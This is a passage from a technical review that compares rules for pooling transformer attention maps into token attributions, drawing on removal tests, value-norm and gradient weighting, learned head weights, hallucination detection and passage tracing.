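| | Qwen2.5 32B | 9.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 | −8.3 | 9.1 |
| | Mistral 7B | 6.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 0.7 | 28.4 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 60.1 | 72.4 | 28.9 | 61.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 4.7 | 16.2 |
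| | Qwen3 4B | 1.1 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 22.3 | 8.6 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 28.9 | 47.3 |
| IMDb | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| | Llama 2 7B | −1.2 | 1.1 | 31.9 | −27.8 | 15.9 |

Average pooling beat both random scores and rollout in every row. The paper's own method, which passes the direction of the correct answer backwards through the layers, beat average pooling in ten rows. Its lead varied by task. With Llama 3.1, it led by 74.8 to 72.4 on SQuAD and by 30.2 to 11.5 on IMDb. Average pooling found nearly all the relevant text when the answer was in one place in the paragraph, but missed much more when the evidence was spread over a whole review.

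Attention does much better in these results than on BoolQ, partly because the output is always the correct answer. Most of the important tokens therefore push it in the same direction, and the problem of signs nearly disappears. Another reason is that the test depends only on how the scores rank the tokens, not on how closely they match the sizes of the effects.

The task probably matters as well. A SQuAD answer appears word for word in the paragraph, so the model can copy it through attention. On BoolQ the model must answer "true" or "false", which need not appear in the passage.

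A test by Huang and Chan supports the idea that BoolQ is hard for attention, though it covers only the last layer. They deleted tokens from the top of each ranking in steps of 5% and tracked the probability that the model's answer flipped. With Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb film reviews, this probability averaged 0.257 for last-layer attention and 0.177 for random scores. On BoolQ, attention barely beat random scores (0.239 against 0.229), while plain gradients reached 0.296. With Mistral 7B, attention beat random scores on BoolQ by a wider margin (0.278 against 0.234), but gradients again did better.

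Rollout did worse than random scores on Known 1000 with all five models, but better than random scores on SQuAD with all four. With the special tokens removed, rollout in a causal model favours the earliest words, which in a short factual statement are often words like "the". Its success on SQuAD might reflect the content of the paragraphs or just the position of the useful sentences. Jantsch and colleagues included no control that ranks tokens by position, so it is impossible to tell which. Rollout scored −27.8 for Llama 2 on film reviews, which means it ranked many of the tokens the model relied on near the bottom.

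Small differences in this table mean little, because each figure comes from a single run with no margin of error, and zeroing vectors makes the inputs unnatural. But neither problem is likely to explain the gap between average pooling and rollout, which was more than 16 points in ten of the eleven rows and about 4 points in the other.

Jantsch and colleagues did not test maximum pooling, so the main evidence on it from input-removal experiments on language models is Chlenski and colleagues' comparison between models.

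### How many layers to pool

In the same table, the last layer alone did slightly better on Known 1000 than the average over all layers in four of five models. On SQuAD, the average did better in all four models, by 2 to 33 points. Finding an answer in a paragraph seems to involve attention in earlier layers that the last layer doesn't repeat.

Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, scores tokens by combining attention with gradients. They summed its maps over 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and found that using all the layers was not always best. They suggest that using too few layers leaves out useful evidence, while using too many adds noise.

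The Grad-ELLM paper then picked the best number for each dataset and model using the same metrics it used to compare methods, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over baselines that had no such choice. The result also doesn't carry over directly to average pooling, because Grad-ELLM replaces the attention weights with a flatter measure of similarity between queries and keys. Anyone with saved attention maps and removal effects could repeat the experiment for plain averages with almost no extra computation.

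Last-layer attention still performed well in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. After correction for the amount of text retained, it had the best average sufficiency of the eight methods Huang and Chan compared (0.619, against 0.510 for random scores) and the second-best comprehensiveness (0.416, against 0.377 for random scores).

With fixed routing, which keeps the attention weights from the original run, last-layer attention beat random scores on both average metrics in both of the smaller models. The margin for comprehensiveness on Mistral was tiny, however (0.609 against 0.602). Several gradient methods still did better, so redistributed attention can't be the only reason attention falls short. Huang and Chan conclude that some words with large weights have little effect on the output.

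### Answers that take several steps

Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the final answer draws partly on the prompt and partly on those steps. A map that keeps only the prompt's columns leaves out the steps, and it also misses any prompt sentence that affected the answer only through them.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect routes. They score the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one, set negative scores to zero and rescale each row to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence over routes of every length is

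$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

If the answer draws 0.6 of its score from an intermediate step, and that step draws 0.5 of its score from the first sentence of the prompt, this route adds 0.3 to the first sentence's score. This resembles rollout, but the routes run through the generated text instead of the layers.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic problems, questions that require several facts, and a task of repeating facts from a list. One of their base methods sums attention over all heads and layers and multiplies the result by integrated gradients. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability, where lower is better. Tracing the indirect routes improved this method in all eight combinations of model and dataset in their main results. The largest improvement, from 0.470 to 0.418, was for Llama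 3 8B on the multi-fact questions.

The attention itself contributed little. Without the tracing step, multiplying by attention beat integrated gradients alone in only two of the eight combinations. A method that replaces each sentence and measures the shift in the model's predictions beat the attention-based one in all eight, though the test favors it by replacing sentences in the same way. Walker and Ewetz did not test average attention without gradients, although its weights are already non-negative and would need only rescaling to fit the formula.

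## Experiments that change what is pooled: value norms, gradients and learned head weights

A pooled map can fail because the rule combines the attention weights badly, or because the weights are poor measures of influence. Comparing rules on the same weights can't separate these causes, so some researchers change the numbers that go into the rule. They multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales or by a gradient, or give some heads more weight than others.

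### Value norms

A head's output is a sum of vectors, and a short vector adds little to a sum even if its weight is large. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ holds the head's output weights. They measure what position $j$ contributes by the length $\lVert A_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ instead of by $A_{ij}$ alone. If a head gives a separator a weight of 0.9 and its transformed vector has length 0.1, the separator contributes 0.09. A word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3.

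On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the vectors in a typical BERT head varied in length by only about 22% around their mean. But heads that attended strongly to SEP tended to get a short vector from it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This helps explain why earlier researchers could change the weights on SEP without affecting BERT's predictions.

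Rare words also had longer vectors than common ones (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words like "the" by shortening their vectors, which none of the three pooling rules can detect.

The mismatch can be larger in other models. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with small weights can have very long value vectors. In its example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

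Value norms only partly correct the attention weights, because they measure a vector's length and ignore its direction. They therefore indicate better than plain weights what information moved, but they don't show what the output depends on.

### Value norms inside rollout

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, put value norms into rollout. They measured how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$ in one layer by

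$$N_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j) + \mathbb{1}[i=j]\, x_i \Big\rVert$$

where the last term is the residual connection, which applies only when $i = j$. The sum over heads comes before the length, so two heads that write opposite vectors cancel out. Averaging their weights could never produce this. The formula also replaces the assumption that attention and the residual connection count equally, since it contains the actual size of both.

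They multiplied these matrices across the 12 layers of BERT, after fine-tuning it on sentences from film reviews (SST-2), on pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other (MNLI) and on hate speech (HateXplain). Then they compared the CLS row with a gradient score, which multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the correct class and takes the length of the result. The table shows the average rank correlation:

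| What they multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual connection | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual at 0.5 (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Value norms, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Value norms, residual at 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
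| Value norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation step | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisation steps (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Standard rollout was useless here because of both its attention weights and its residual weight. On SST-2, switching to value norms raised the correlation from −0.24 to 0.48, correcting the residual weight raised it to 0.19, and doing both raised it to 0.73. On HateXplain, correcting the residual weight helped slightly more than switching to value norms. The measured residual comes from vector lengths, so even the third row uses more than attention weights. The weights that Herasimchyk and colleagues measured had suggested the same weakness in language models.

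The collapse in the seventh row shows the risk of a partial correction. Each BERT layer rescales its vectors twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few extreme weights in the first rescaling run opposite to those in the second. They suspect that the two rescalings partly undo each other, so including only one distorts the map.

They also compared single layers with rollout across all layers on SST-2. The full method scored 0.41 on the last layer alone and 0.77 after multiplying the maps from all layers. Without the residual connection, multiplying only raised the score from 0.40 to 0.44, so combining layers helped much only when the residual connection was properly weighted.

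The comparison was with single layers only, so it doesn't show that multiplying layers is better than averaging them. Agreement with gradients also doesn't guarantee agreement with removal effects. Some of the agreement with gradients may be automatic, since a token with a long input vector can score high on both measures.

Mehri and colleagues made part of the missing comparison in removal tests on image classifiers. They kept GlobEnc's value norms but added the layers' maps instead of multiplying them, and the results improved, as they did for plain attention and ALTI. So for these image models, multiplying the maps hurt the results even with better inputs. GlobEnc's rolled-out maps had faded to almost nothing on EVA Large, though not on the smaller ViT Base.

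DecompX, a later method, splits every vector into the parts that came from each input token and carries these parts through the network separately. It turns them into scores only at the output, so it doesn't pool layer maps. Parts that point in opposite directions can therefore cancel along the way, and the scores refer to a chosen class, whereas GlobEnc and ALTI give the same map for every class.

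Even so, Mehri and colleagues saw noise from the early layers in DecompX, so some of that noise does not come from how rollout treats attention weights. Combined with SkipPLUS, DecompX beat nearly every other method they tested, though a mixture of attention and gradients matched it on the insertion tests with EVA Large.

### Gradients

A cheaper way to make a map specific to one class is to weight attention by gradients. Chefer and colleagues compute the gradient of the score $y_t$ for class $t$ with respect to every attention weight, multiply it by the weight, set negative products to zero and average over the $H$ heads:

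$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \left( \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A^{(h)}} \odot A^{(h)} \right)^{+}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell. The resulting maps then go through the additive update described earlier.

The gradient includes the value vector. If $g_i$ is the gradient of $y_t$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$, then

$$A_{ij} \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij} \, (g_i \cdot v_j)$$

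The product is large only if the weight is large and the value vector is long enough and points in a direction that raises the score. It estimates how much $y_t$ would fall if one cut only that link. A sink with a tiny value vector gets almost no credit, so there is no need to remove it by hand.

Setting negative products to zero stops evidence against a class from counting in its favour, but it also prevents cancellation. If one head's link to a token has a product of 0.6 and another head's link to it has −0.6, the two effects cancel, yet $\bar{A}$ gives the token 0.3. The final map also can't show which parts of the input are evidence against the class.

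Chefer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on two models that answer questions about pictures. They removed image parts or question words, highest score first, and tracked accuracy. This table shows the area under the curve, so lower is better:

| Model and what they removed | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, image patches | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.32 |
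| VisualBERT, image regions | 50.85 | 58.41 | 49.90 |
| VisualBERT, question words | 36.52 | 40.77 | 31.66 |
| LXMERT, image regions | 54.17 | 57.23 | 51.10 |
| LXMERT, question words | 32.56 | 39.29 | 21.61 |

The gradient-weighted maps beat rollout in all five cases, by the widest margin on LXMERT's question words. Removing the least important parts first gave the same ranking each time. Of the two question-answering models, VisualBERT gives the cleaner comparison, because Chefer and colleagues had to adapt rollout to LXMERT's separate attention between text and image. The areas for image regions stay high under every method because a model can often produce the right answer from the question alone.

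I would not credit the whole gain to picking better heads, because the method also gives the residual connection more weight than rollout does. Modarressi and colleagues showed that correcting this weight alone can improve rollout a lot. Chefer and colleagues' ablations vary the normalisation and the update rules, but don't include plain rollout with a heavier residual.

The advantage also does not hold on every model. Mehri and colleagues found that this method did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA Large. They also found that adding its layer maps instead of multiplying them made little difference. The choice between a sum and a product seems to matter less when the inputs are already weighted by gradient.

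Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, use gradients more sparingly. They keep the attention maps as they are and give each head one weight before rollout:

$$w_h = \frac{\lVert G_h \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert G_k \rVert}$$

where $G_h$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score for head $h$. They measure its size either by adding absolute values (L1) or by taking the root of the summed squares (L2). Both discard the sign, so a head that pushes against the prediction counts as much as one that supports it.

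They tested GMAR on a large vision transformer that they had fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Confidence lost when only the highlighted part is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 12.17 | 11.97 | 25.8% |
| GMAR, L1 | 10.62 | 12.15 | 23.9% |
| GMAR, L2 | 10.64 | 12.16 | 22.1% |
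| Grad-CAM | 10.09 | 10.75 | 22.6% |

GMAR improved on rollout throughout, but rollout was a weak baseline. Rollout's insertion area was slightly below its deletion area, so it may have done no better than a random order. GMAR's insertion area was about 1.5 points above its deletion area, which suggests that the head weights added information. Grad-CAM still had the best deletion area.

The printed algorithm also differs slightly from rollout. It adds the identity matrix after multiplying by each layer's map, when it should add it to the map before multiplying. The total therefore omits paths that take an attention step in an early layer and then stay in place. The algorithm also uses one set of head weights for all layers, so heads in different layers get the same weight just because they have the same index. Separate weights for each layer might work better.

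Any gradient method needs a backward pass for each output it explains, so compute time grows with the length of the output. On Qwen3-VL, a model that reasons about images, Kang and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per ten generated tokens for a simple gradient method and 0.02 seconds for average attention.

The gradient-weighted map depends on the class being explained, which is mostly an advantage for attribution. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, the area for ViT-Base fell from 17.32 to 16.72, so the map responded to the choice of class. The plain map is better for someone who only wants to know where the model attended, because the gradient-weighted map also depends on the class.

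### Learned head weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the raw attention weights and learn how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, gives part $i$ of the prompt the score

$$s_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, a_i^{(l,h)}$$

where $a_i^{(l,h)}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the part, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If all the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are equal, this is average pooling. They fit the coefficients to removal effects as follows:

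1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them, and treat each token of the context as a part.
2. For each prompt, remove a random half or so of the parts by blocking attention to them. Do this 32 times, recording the log-odds of the original answer each time.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the scores of the parts that remain.
4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them over 1,000 training steps to raise the correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs.

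Scoring a new prompt requires only its attention weights and the learned coefficients. Because the coefficients can be negative, a part of the prompt can get a negative score, but only if it receives attention from heads that usually attend to unhelpful text.

In one of the toy model's five versions with identical attention maps, only the first head in layer 1 writes and one head is active in layer 2, so token a's true share, leaving out c, is 0.60. Average pooling gives it 0.25, but the learned score is exactly 0.60 if the first head's coefficient is five times the sum of the other three. Suitable coefficients also exist for the other four versions, because the removal effects supply the information that the maps lack.

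But the scores use only direct attention from the readout position. If b had attended to itself in layer 1 instead of to a, the true share of a would have been 0.38, and the same coefficients would still give 0.60. Learned weights can make up for indirect routes only if those routes are similar from one prompt to the next.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each dataset, using the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They plot the scores instead of listing them, but the pattern is clear:

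| Model | Tasks | Average attention | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News summaries and three kinds of question answering | Worse than AT2 | About as good as many removals per example |
| Phi-3.5-mini | The same | Poor | About as good as many removals per example |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Tracing answers to the model's written reasoning | Worse than AT2 | About as good as many removals per example |

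The baseline that uses many removals fits a separate linear model to each example. AT2 also beat a gradient baseline on all three models. In a question-answering task, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest improved the answers more than keeping only those that average attention scored highest.

For Phi-3.5-mini, averaging the attention gave a bad map, but weighting the same values differently gave a good one, so the problem was mostly that averaging treats all heads equally. No simple shortcut replaces fitting the weights, because the largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread over all the layers of the other two models.

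Training takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model, so it takes less compute than 32 runs per example once there are more than about 2,000 examples to score. After training, scoring an example takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if that includes recomputing the attention weights.

AT2 has an advantage in these tests because it was trained on the same kind of removal they use. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point to other limits. Its scores are additive, so they can't represent two facts that matter only together. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then writes, and learning which heads matter doesn't remove this ambiguity.

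Indirect routes are a bigger problem in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's outputs back to the earlier messages and tool results they came from. AT2's weights did better than a uniform average over heads and layers, but following the attribution back from turn to turn helped far more. On TauBench, a test of tool-using agents, this tracing raised the share of true sources found from about 20% to 80–90%.

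### Visual reasoning and the choice of training tasks

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, apply the same idea to models that write out their reasoning about an image. They use features from a separate vision model to divide each image into 16 to 128 regions, such as objects or blocks of text. For each reasoning step, they average each head's attention to each region and combine these averages using one learned coefficient per head. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each and took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

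The next table compares the learned weights with average attention and with AttnLRP, one of the methods from the image experiments. The figures are averages over five types of task, and higher is better:

| Model | LDS: average attention | LDS: AttnLRP | LDS: learned weights | Top-5 drop: average attention | Top-5 drop: AttnLRP | Top-5 drop: learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
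| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Random scores had an LDS of about 0.30, so average attention was only slightly better than chance. The learned weights used the same attention and roughly matched AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the time. Replacing the single coefficients with larger neural networks did not improve accuracy. Like AT2, the learned weights had an advantage because they were trained on the kind of removal used in the test.

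An obvious objection is that the useful heads depend on the task. A head that reads numbers off a chart may be irrelevant to a question about a street scene. Kang and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-VL by training on one type of task and testing on the others. The table shows the LDS for each test task:

| Test task | Average attention | Weights from the least suitable other task | Weights from the same task | Weights from a mixture of all five |
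|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Science | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Documents | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| General images | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The objection is partly right. Kang and colleagues say that most transfers between tasks keep 75 to 90% of the score, but this overstates how well the weights transfer, because random scores already reach 0.30. The worst transfers keep only 40 to 50% of the gain over average attention. The loss is also larger for the top-5 drop. On documents, weights learned from mathematics reached 0.48, compared with 0.78 for weights learned from documents and 0.33 for average attention.

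Even so, weights learned on a different task from the test task always beat equal weights, and weights learned on the mixture did about as well as those learned on the test task. In the AT2 experiments, weights from general datasets also worked about as well as task-specific ones. Those datasets were mixtures too, one of summarising, extracting information and answering questions, and the other of problems in law, logic and mathematics. Someone who wants a single set of head weights for a model should therefore fit it on varied prompts and check it again before using it on a new kind of task.

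## Comparisons on practical tasks

Fitting head weights to removal effects takes thousands of extra runs. A developer who wants to detect made-up answers, or to find the passage behind an answer, can skip that step, try several pooling rules and keep whichever works best.

This is a sensible way to build a detector but a weak test of attribution, because a map can help with a task without showing what the output depends on. Suppose a detector flags answers for which the mean attention per prompt token is low, and longer questions are harder. A row of attention weights sums to 1, so the mean can't exceed 0.05 for a prompt of 20 tokens or 0.025 for one of 40. The detector can then beat chance just by measuring question length.

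A faithful map can also fail at the task of separating a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, if the model relies on the same words in both. A good task score shows that the pooled map kept some information the system could use, and comparing pooling rules shows which one kept more of that information in that system.

### Detecting made-up answers

Huang and colleagues built RePPL on the idea that a model's attention to the question shifts from one answer to the next when the model is unsure. The method has five steps:

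1. Let the model answer by always taking the most probable next token. This is the answer to check.
2. Sample ten more answers at random.
3. For each sampled answer, pool the attention maps and average the rows that belong to the answer, which leaves one score per prompt token.
4. Measure how much each prompt token's score varies over the ten answers, and combine the results into one number.
5. Multiply this number by a measure of how improbable the answer from step 1 was.

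For step 4, let $\mu_i$ be the mean of token $i$'s ten scores and $\sigma_i$ their standard deviation. At the default setting, the variation score for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{InnerPPL} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)$$

A token that scores 0.02 in five answers and 0.04 in the other five has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it contributes log(1.33), or 0.29. A token that scores 0.03 every time contributes nothing. Doubling all of a token's scores doesn't change its contribution, because the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean stays the same.

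The improbability measure in step 5 is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, divided by the average length of the ten sampled answers. Huang and colleagues chose this divisor because the standard answer tends to be shorter than the sampled ones when the model is certain, and about the same length when the model is making something up.

RePPL was tested on four sets of questions. TriviaQA and NQ (Natural Questions) give the model only a question, while CoQA and SQuAD also give it a passage. An answer counted as made up if a separate sentence-comparison model rated its similarity to the reference answer below 0.9. The metric was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen made-up answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is no better than chance.

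On Qwen2.5-7B, average pooling gave better results than maximum pooling or rollout in every comparison, which Huang and colleagues call unexpected. They plot these results without listing the numbers, but they do list how much each half of the method contributes when it uses average pooling:

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | NQ | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation of the maps only | 83.2 | 80.1 | 76.3 | 75.3 |
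| Improbability of the answer only | 78.2 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 76.1 |
| Both multiplied | 83.5 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 78.1 |

The maps are informative on their own. Adding them to the probabilities improves the score by only half a point on TriviaQA, but by more than five points on CoQA.

### Why the raw maps rank differently

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues used the pooled scores directly as a sign of hallucination, without looking at how they vary. They took a random fifth of TriviaQA and of SQuAD, set the lowest 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the token scores to zero, and measured the AUC each time:

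| Scores used | TriviaQA, average | SQuAD, all scores kept | SQuAD, 75% set to zero | SQuAD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum pooling | 62.5 | 50.2 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Average pooling | 59.2 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 52.0 |
| Rollout | 55.2 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| Variation of the maps (InnerPPL) | 79.2 | 74.2 | 73.2 | 73.8 |

On TriviaQA, maximum pooling ranked first instead of average pooling. The SQuAD results barely separate the three methods. A fifth of that dataset is about 1,200 questions, so an AUC near 50 has a standard error of at least 1.7 points, and all three methods' average AUCs are within two standard errors of chance. The order of maximum and average pooling also changes with how many scores are set to zero.

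The order of the rules can change because the raw test uses the level of the scores, while RePPL uses their relative variation. Suppose one rule gives a token 0.3 for every sampled answer to a question the model gets right, and alternates between 0.2 and 0.4 on a question it gets wrong. The mean is 0.3 for both questions, so only the variation separates them. If another rule gives a steady 0.5 on the first question and a steady 0.9 on the second, the raw scores separate the questions, but the variation doesn't because it is zero for both.

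Huang and colleagues don't explain why average pooling does best on variation, but it is plausibly because averaging reduces noise. A maximum comes from a single head, so it can jump when one unrelated head shifts, or stay near 1 while many other heads change. Averaging over hundreds of heads cancels much of the unrelated movement and keeps the shifts that many heads share. Standard rollout would have a different problem, since it puts most of its weight on the first token whatever the answer is. But the rollout version here uses the flawed formula discussed earlier, so its last place is weak evidence against rollout itself.

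### What the detector responds to

Neither of these tests measures dependence on the input. The masking applied to the scores, not the text, so nobody reran the model with words removed from the prompt. Huang and colleagues say they want to find tokens that tend to induce hallucination, which they distinguish from tokens that contribute to the output.

The variation score also depends on whether the sampled answers differ, not just on how the model uses the prompt. If all ten answers are the same, their attention maps are the same too, and the score is zero. (RePPL adds a small constant before multiplying, so that an improbable answer can still be flagged.) EigenScore, an earlier method that measures how far apart the sampled answers' internal vectors are, needs no attention maps and reached an average AUC of 79.5, against 81.3 for RePPL.

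A detector can work well without a map of the input. On all four datasets combined, a small classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's internal vectors scored 89.4, while RePPL scored 83.7. Unlike RePPL, the classifier needs labelled training examples.

Huang and colleagues also compared the pooled scores with the variation scores token by token and found a negative correlation. They interpret this as a sign that uncertainty disturbs the normal attention pattern. But some of the correlation probably comes from the formula for the variation score, which divides the standard deviation by the mean. If two tokens' scores both have a standard deviation of 0.01 but have means of 0.02 and 0.2, their variation scores are 0.5 and 0.05, so the token with less attention looks ten times as uncertain.

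The map that RePPL shows users tends to highlight tokens that the pooled attention map ranks low. If average pooling were a good attribution method, the answer would hardly depend on many of the highlighted tokens. Average pooling's success inside RePPL supports using it there, but doesn't justify reading an average map as an explanation.

### Training attention to match an image generator

*Diffusion Instruction Tuning* uses pooled maps to change a model instead of monitoring it. Its method, Lavender, fine-tunes a vision-language model so that the model's map for each word resembles the map for the same word in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The training loss is

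$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum \lVert M - M_{\text{SD}} \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $M$ is the model's pooled map after a small network has adjusted it, and $M_{\text{SD}}$ is the map from Stable Diffusion. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters.

When a model is trained with a loss on its pooled attention, the pooling rule determines which heads the training changes. If the model has 256 maps and the loss would fall with more weight on a patch, average pooling sends 1/256 of the correction to every map. Maximum pooling sends the whole correction to the map with the largest weight on that patch. A rule could work well for training and still poorly summarize what the model did before it was trained this way.

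The main comparison used Llama 3.2-11B, in which text attends to the image in eight layers. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on Flickr-1k, a small set of captioned photographs, and tested it on eight benchmarks. They compared six ways of combining the attention maps: an average over layers, a maximum over layers, a maximum over layers and heads, two rules that accumulate the maps across layers, and a learned aggregator.

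The accumulation rules are the cell-by-cell product and sum that the paper calls attention flow, not the maximum-flow method. The results appear as plots, and the accompanying text describes this order:

| Rule | Result after 20 epochs |
|---|---|
| Learned aggregator | Best |
| Adding the layers' maps | Second |
| Average over layers; maximum over layers | Middle |
| Multiplying the layers' maps | Worst |

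Multiplication probably fails because it exaggerates differences. If one patch gets a weight of 0.2 in all eight layers and another gets 0.1, multiplying the maps makes the first patch's score 256 times the second's, while adding them makes it twice as large. The paper likewise attributes the failure to "excessive compression".

The gap between adding and averaging is more puzzling. The two differ only by a constant factor, so they rank the patches for each word identically if they combine the heads in the same way. The accumulation rules also correct for the causal mask by multiplying the map of the $t$-th of $N$ text tokens by $t/N$, but this only changes how much each word counts. The difference in benchmark scores must therefore come from the scale of the maps, the weighting of words or chance variation in training. None of these concerns which patches the map highlights, so a gap of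 similar size between two other rules would also be hard to interpret.

In about a fifth of the layers, the learned aggregator adds a second set of query and key weights next to the original ones, and training aligns the attention map that these new weights produce, so it is hardly a pooling rule. It was second worst after 5 epochs and best after 20, while adding the maps did well early and then levelled off. The ranking therefore depends on training time, which is unrelated to how faithfully a rule describes the original model.

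The paper uses Stable Diffusion's attention as the target because it assumes that attention with lower entropy, which concentrates on fewer places, is closer to an ideal. But low entropy doesn't make attention correct, since a head that puts all its weight on an attention sink has zero entropy. The target maps are also averages over Stable Diffusion's layers and generation steps, so they already depend on a choice of pooling rule.

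*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) also favours concentrated attention. It weights heads based on their entropy, so that focused heads count more. This raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.7 percentage points over a plain average of heads on five classification benchmarks, including from 80.1% to 84.8% on news articles (AG News).

In that system, the combined attention feeds into the prediction, so accuracy is the right measure for choosing a pooling rule. The same weighting might work less well for an attention map of an already trained language model, because an idle head that attends only to the attention sink is as focused as a head can be and would get one of the largest weights.

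### Finding the passage behind an answer

*AttnTrace* traces an answer back to passages in a long context, a task closer to attribution. The researchers added passages that each led the model to the same incorrect answer, so they knew in advance which passages should rank highest. They then counted how many of the five top-ranked passages were ones they had added.

Before ranking passages, one has to combine the scores of the tokens in each. AttnTrace averages attention over all heads, layers and answer tokens, which gives every token $i$ in the context a score $a_i$. The score of a passage $C$ is then the average over the set $R$ of its $K$ highest-scoring tokens:

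$$s(C) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in R} a_i$$

With $K = 1$ this is the maximum over tokens, and with $K$ equal to the passage length it is the average. The choice between average and maximum pooling thus comes up again at the level of tokens, where intermediate values of $K$ give options between the two.

The researchers observed that attention within a passage tends to fall on a few tokens, often full stops, and that the other weights are noisy. Suppose two passages have 100 tokens each. In the first, five tokens score 0.02 and the rest 0.0005. In the second, every token scores 0.0015. The plain averages are 0.00148 and 0.0015, so the second passage scores slightly higher. With $K = 5$, the first passage scores 0.02, far above the second's 0.0015.

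In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on contexts of about 11,000 words, values of $K$ from 5 to 10 worked best, and larger values gave gradually worse results. The largest reported difference was in tests where each context contained a random tenth of the passages. In those tests, $K = 5$ improved precision (the share of selected passages that were correct) by 10% and recall (the share of correct passages found) by 7% compared with $K = 100$, which is close to a plain average for passages of 100 words.

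The full method's advantage over plain averaging is larger, with precision rising from 0.75 to 0.95 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. This figure says little about $K$, however, because the full method also averages the scores over many random subsets of the passages. (The learned head weights of AT2 scored only 0.66 on this test, lower than equal weights.)

Full stops may be an exception to the usual advice to exclude attention sinks. The researchers suspect that the model uses them to collect information about the preceding sentence. If so, dropping all high-attention punctuation from a map would discard the best evidence of which passage mattered.

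### How repeated evidence dilutes attention

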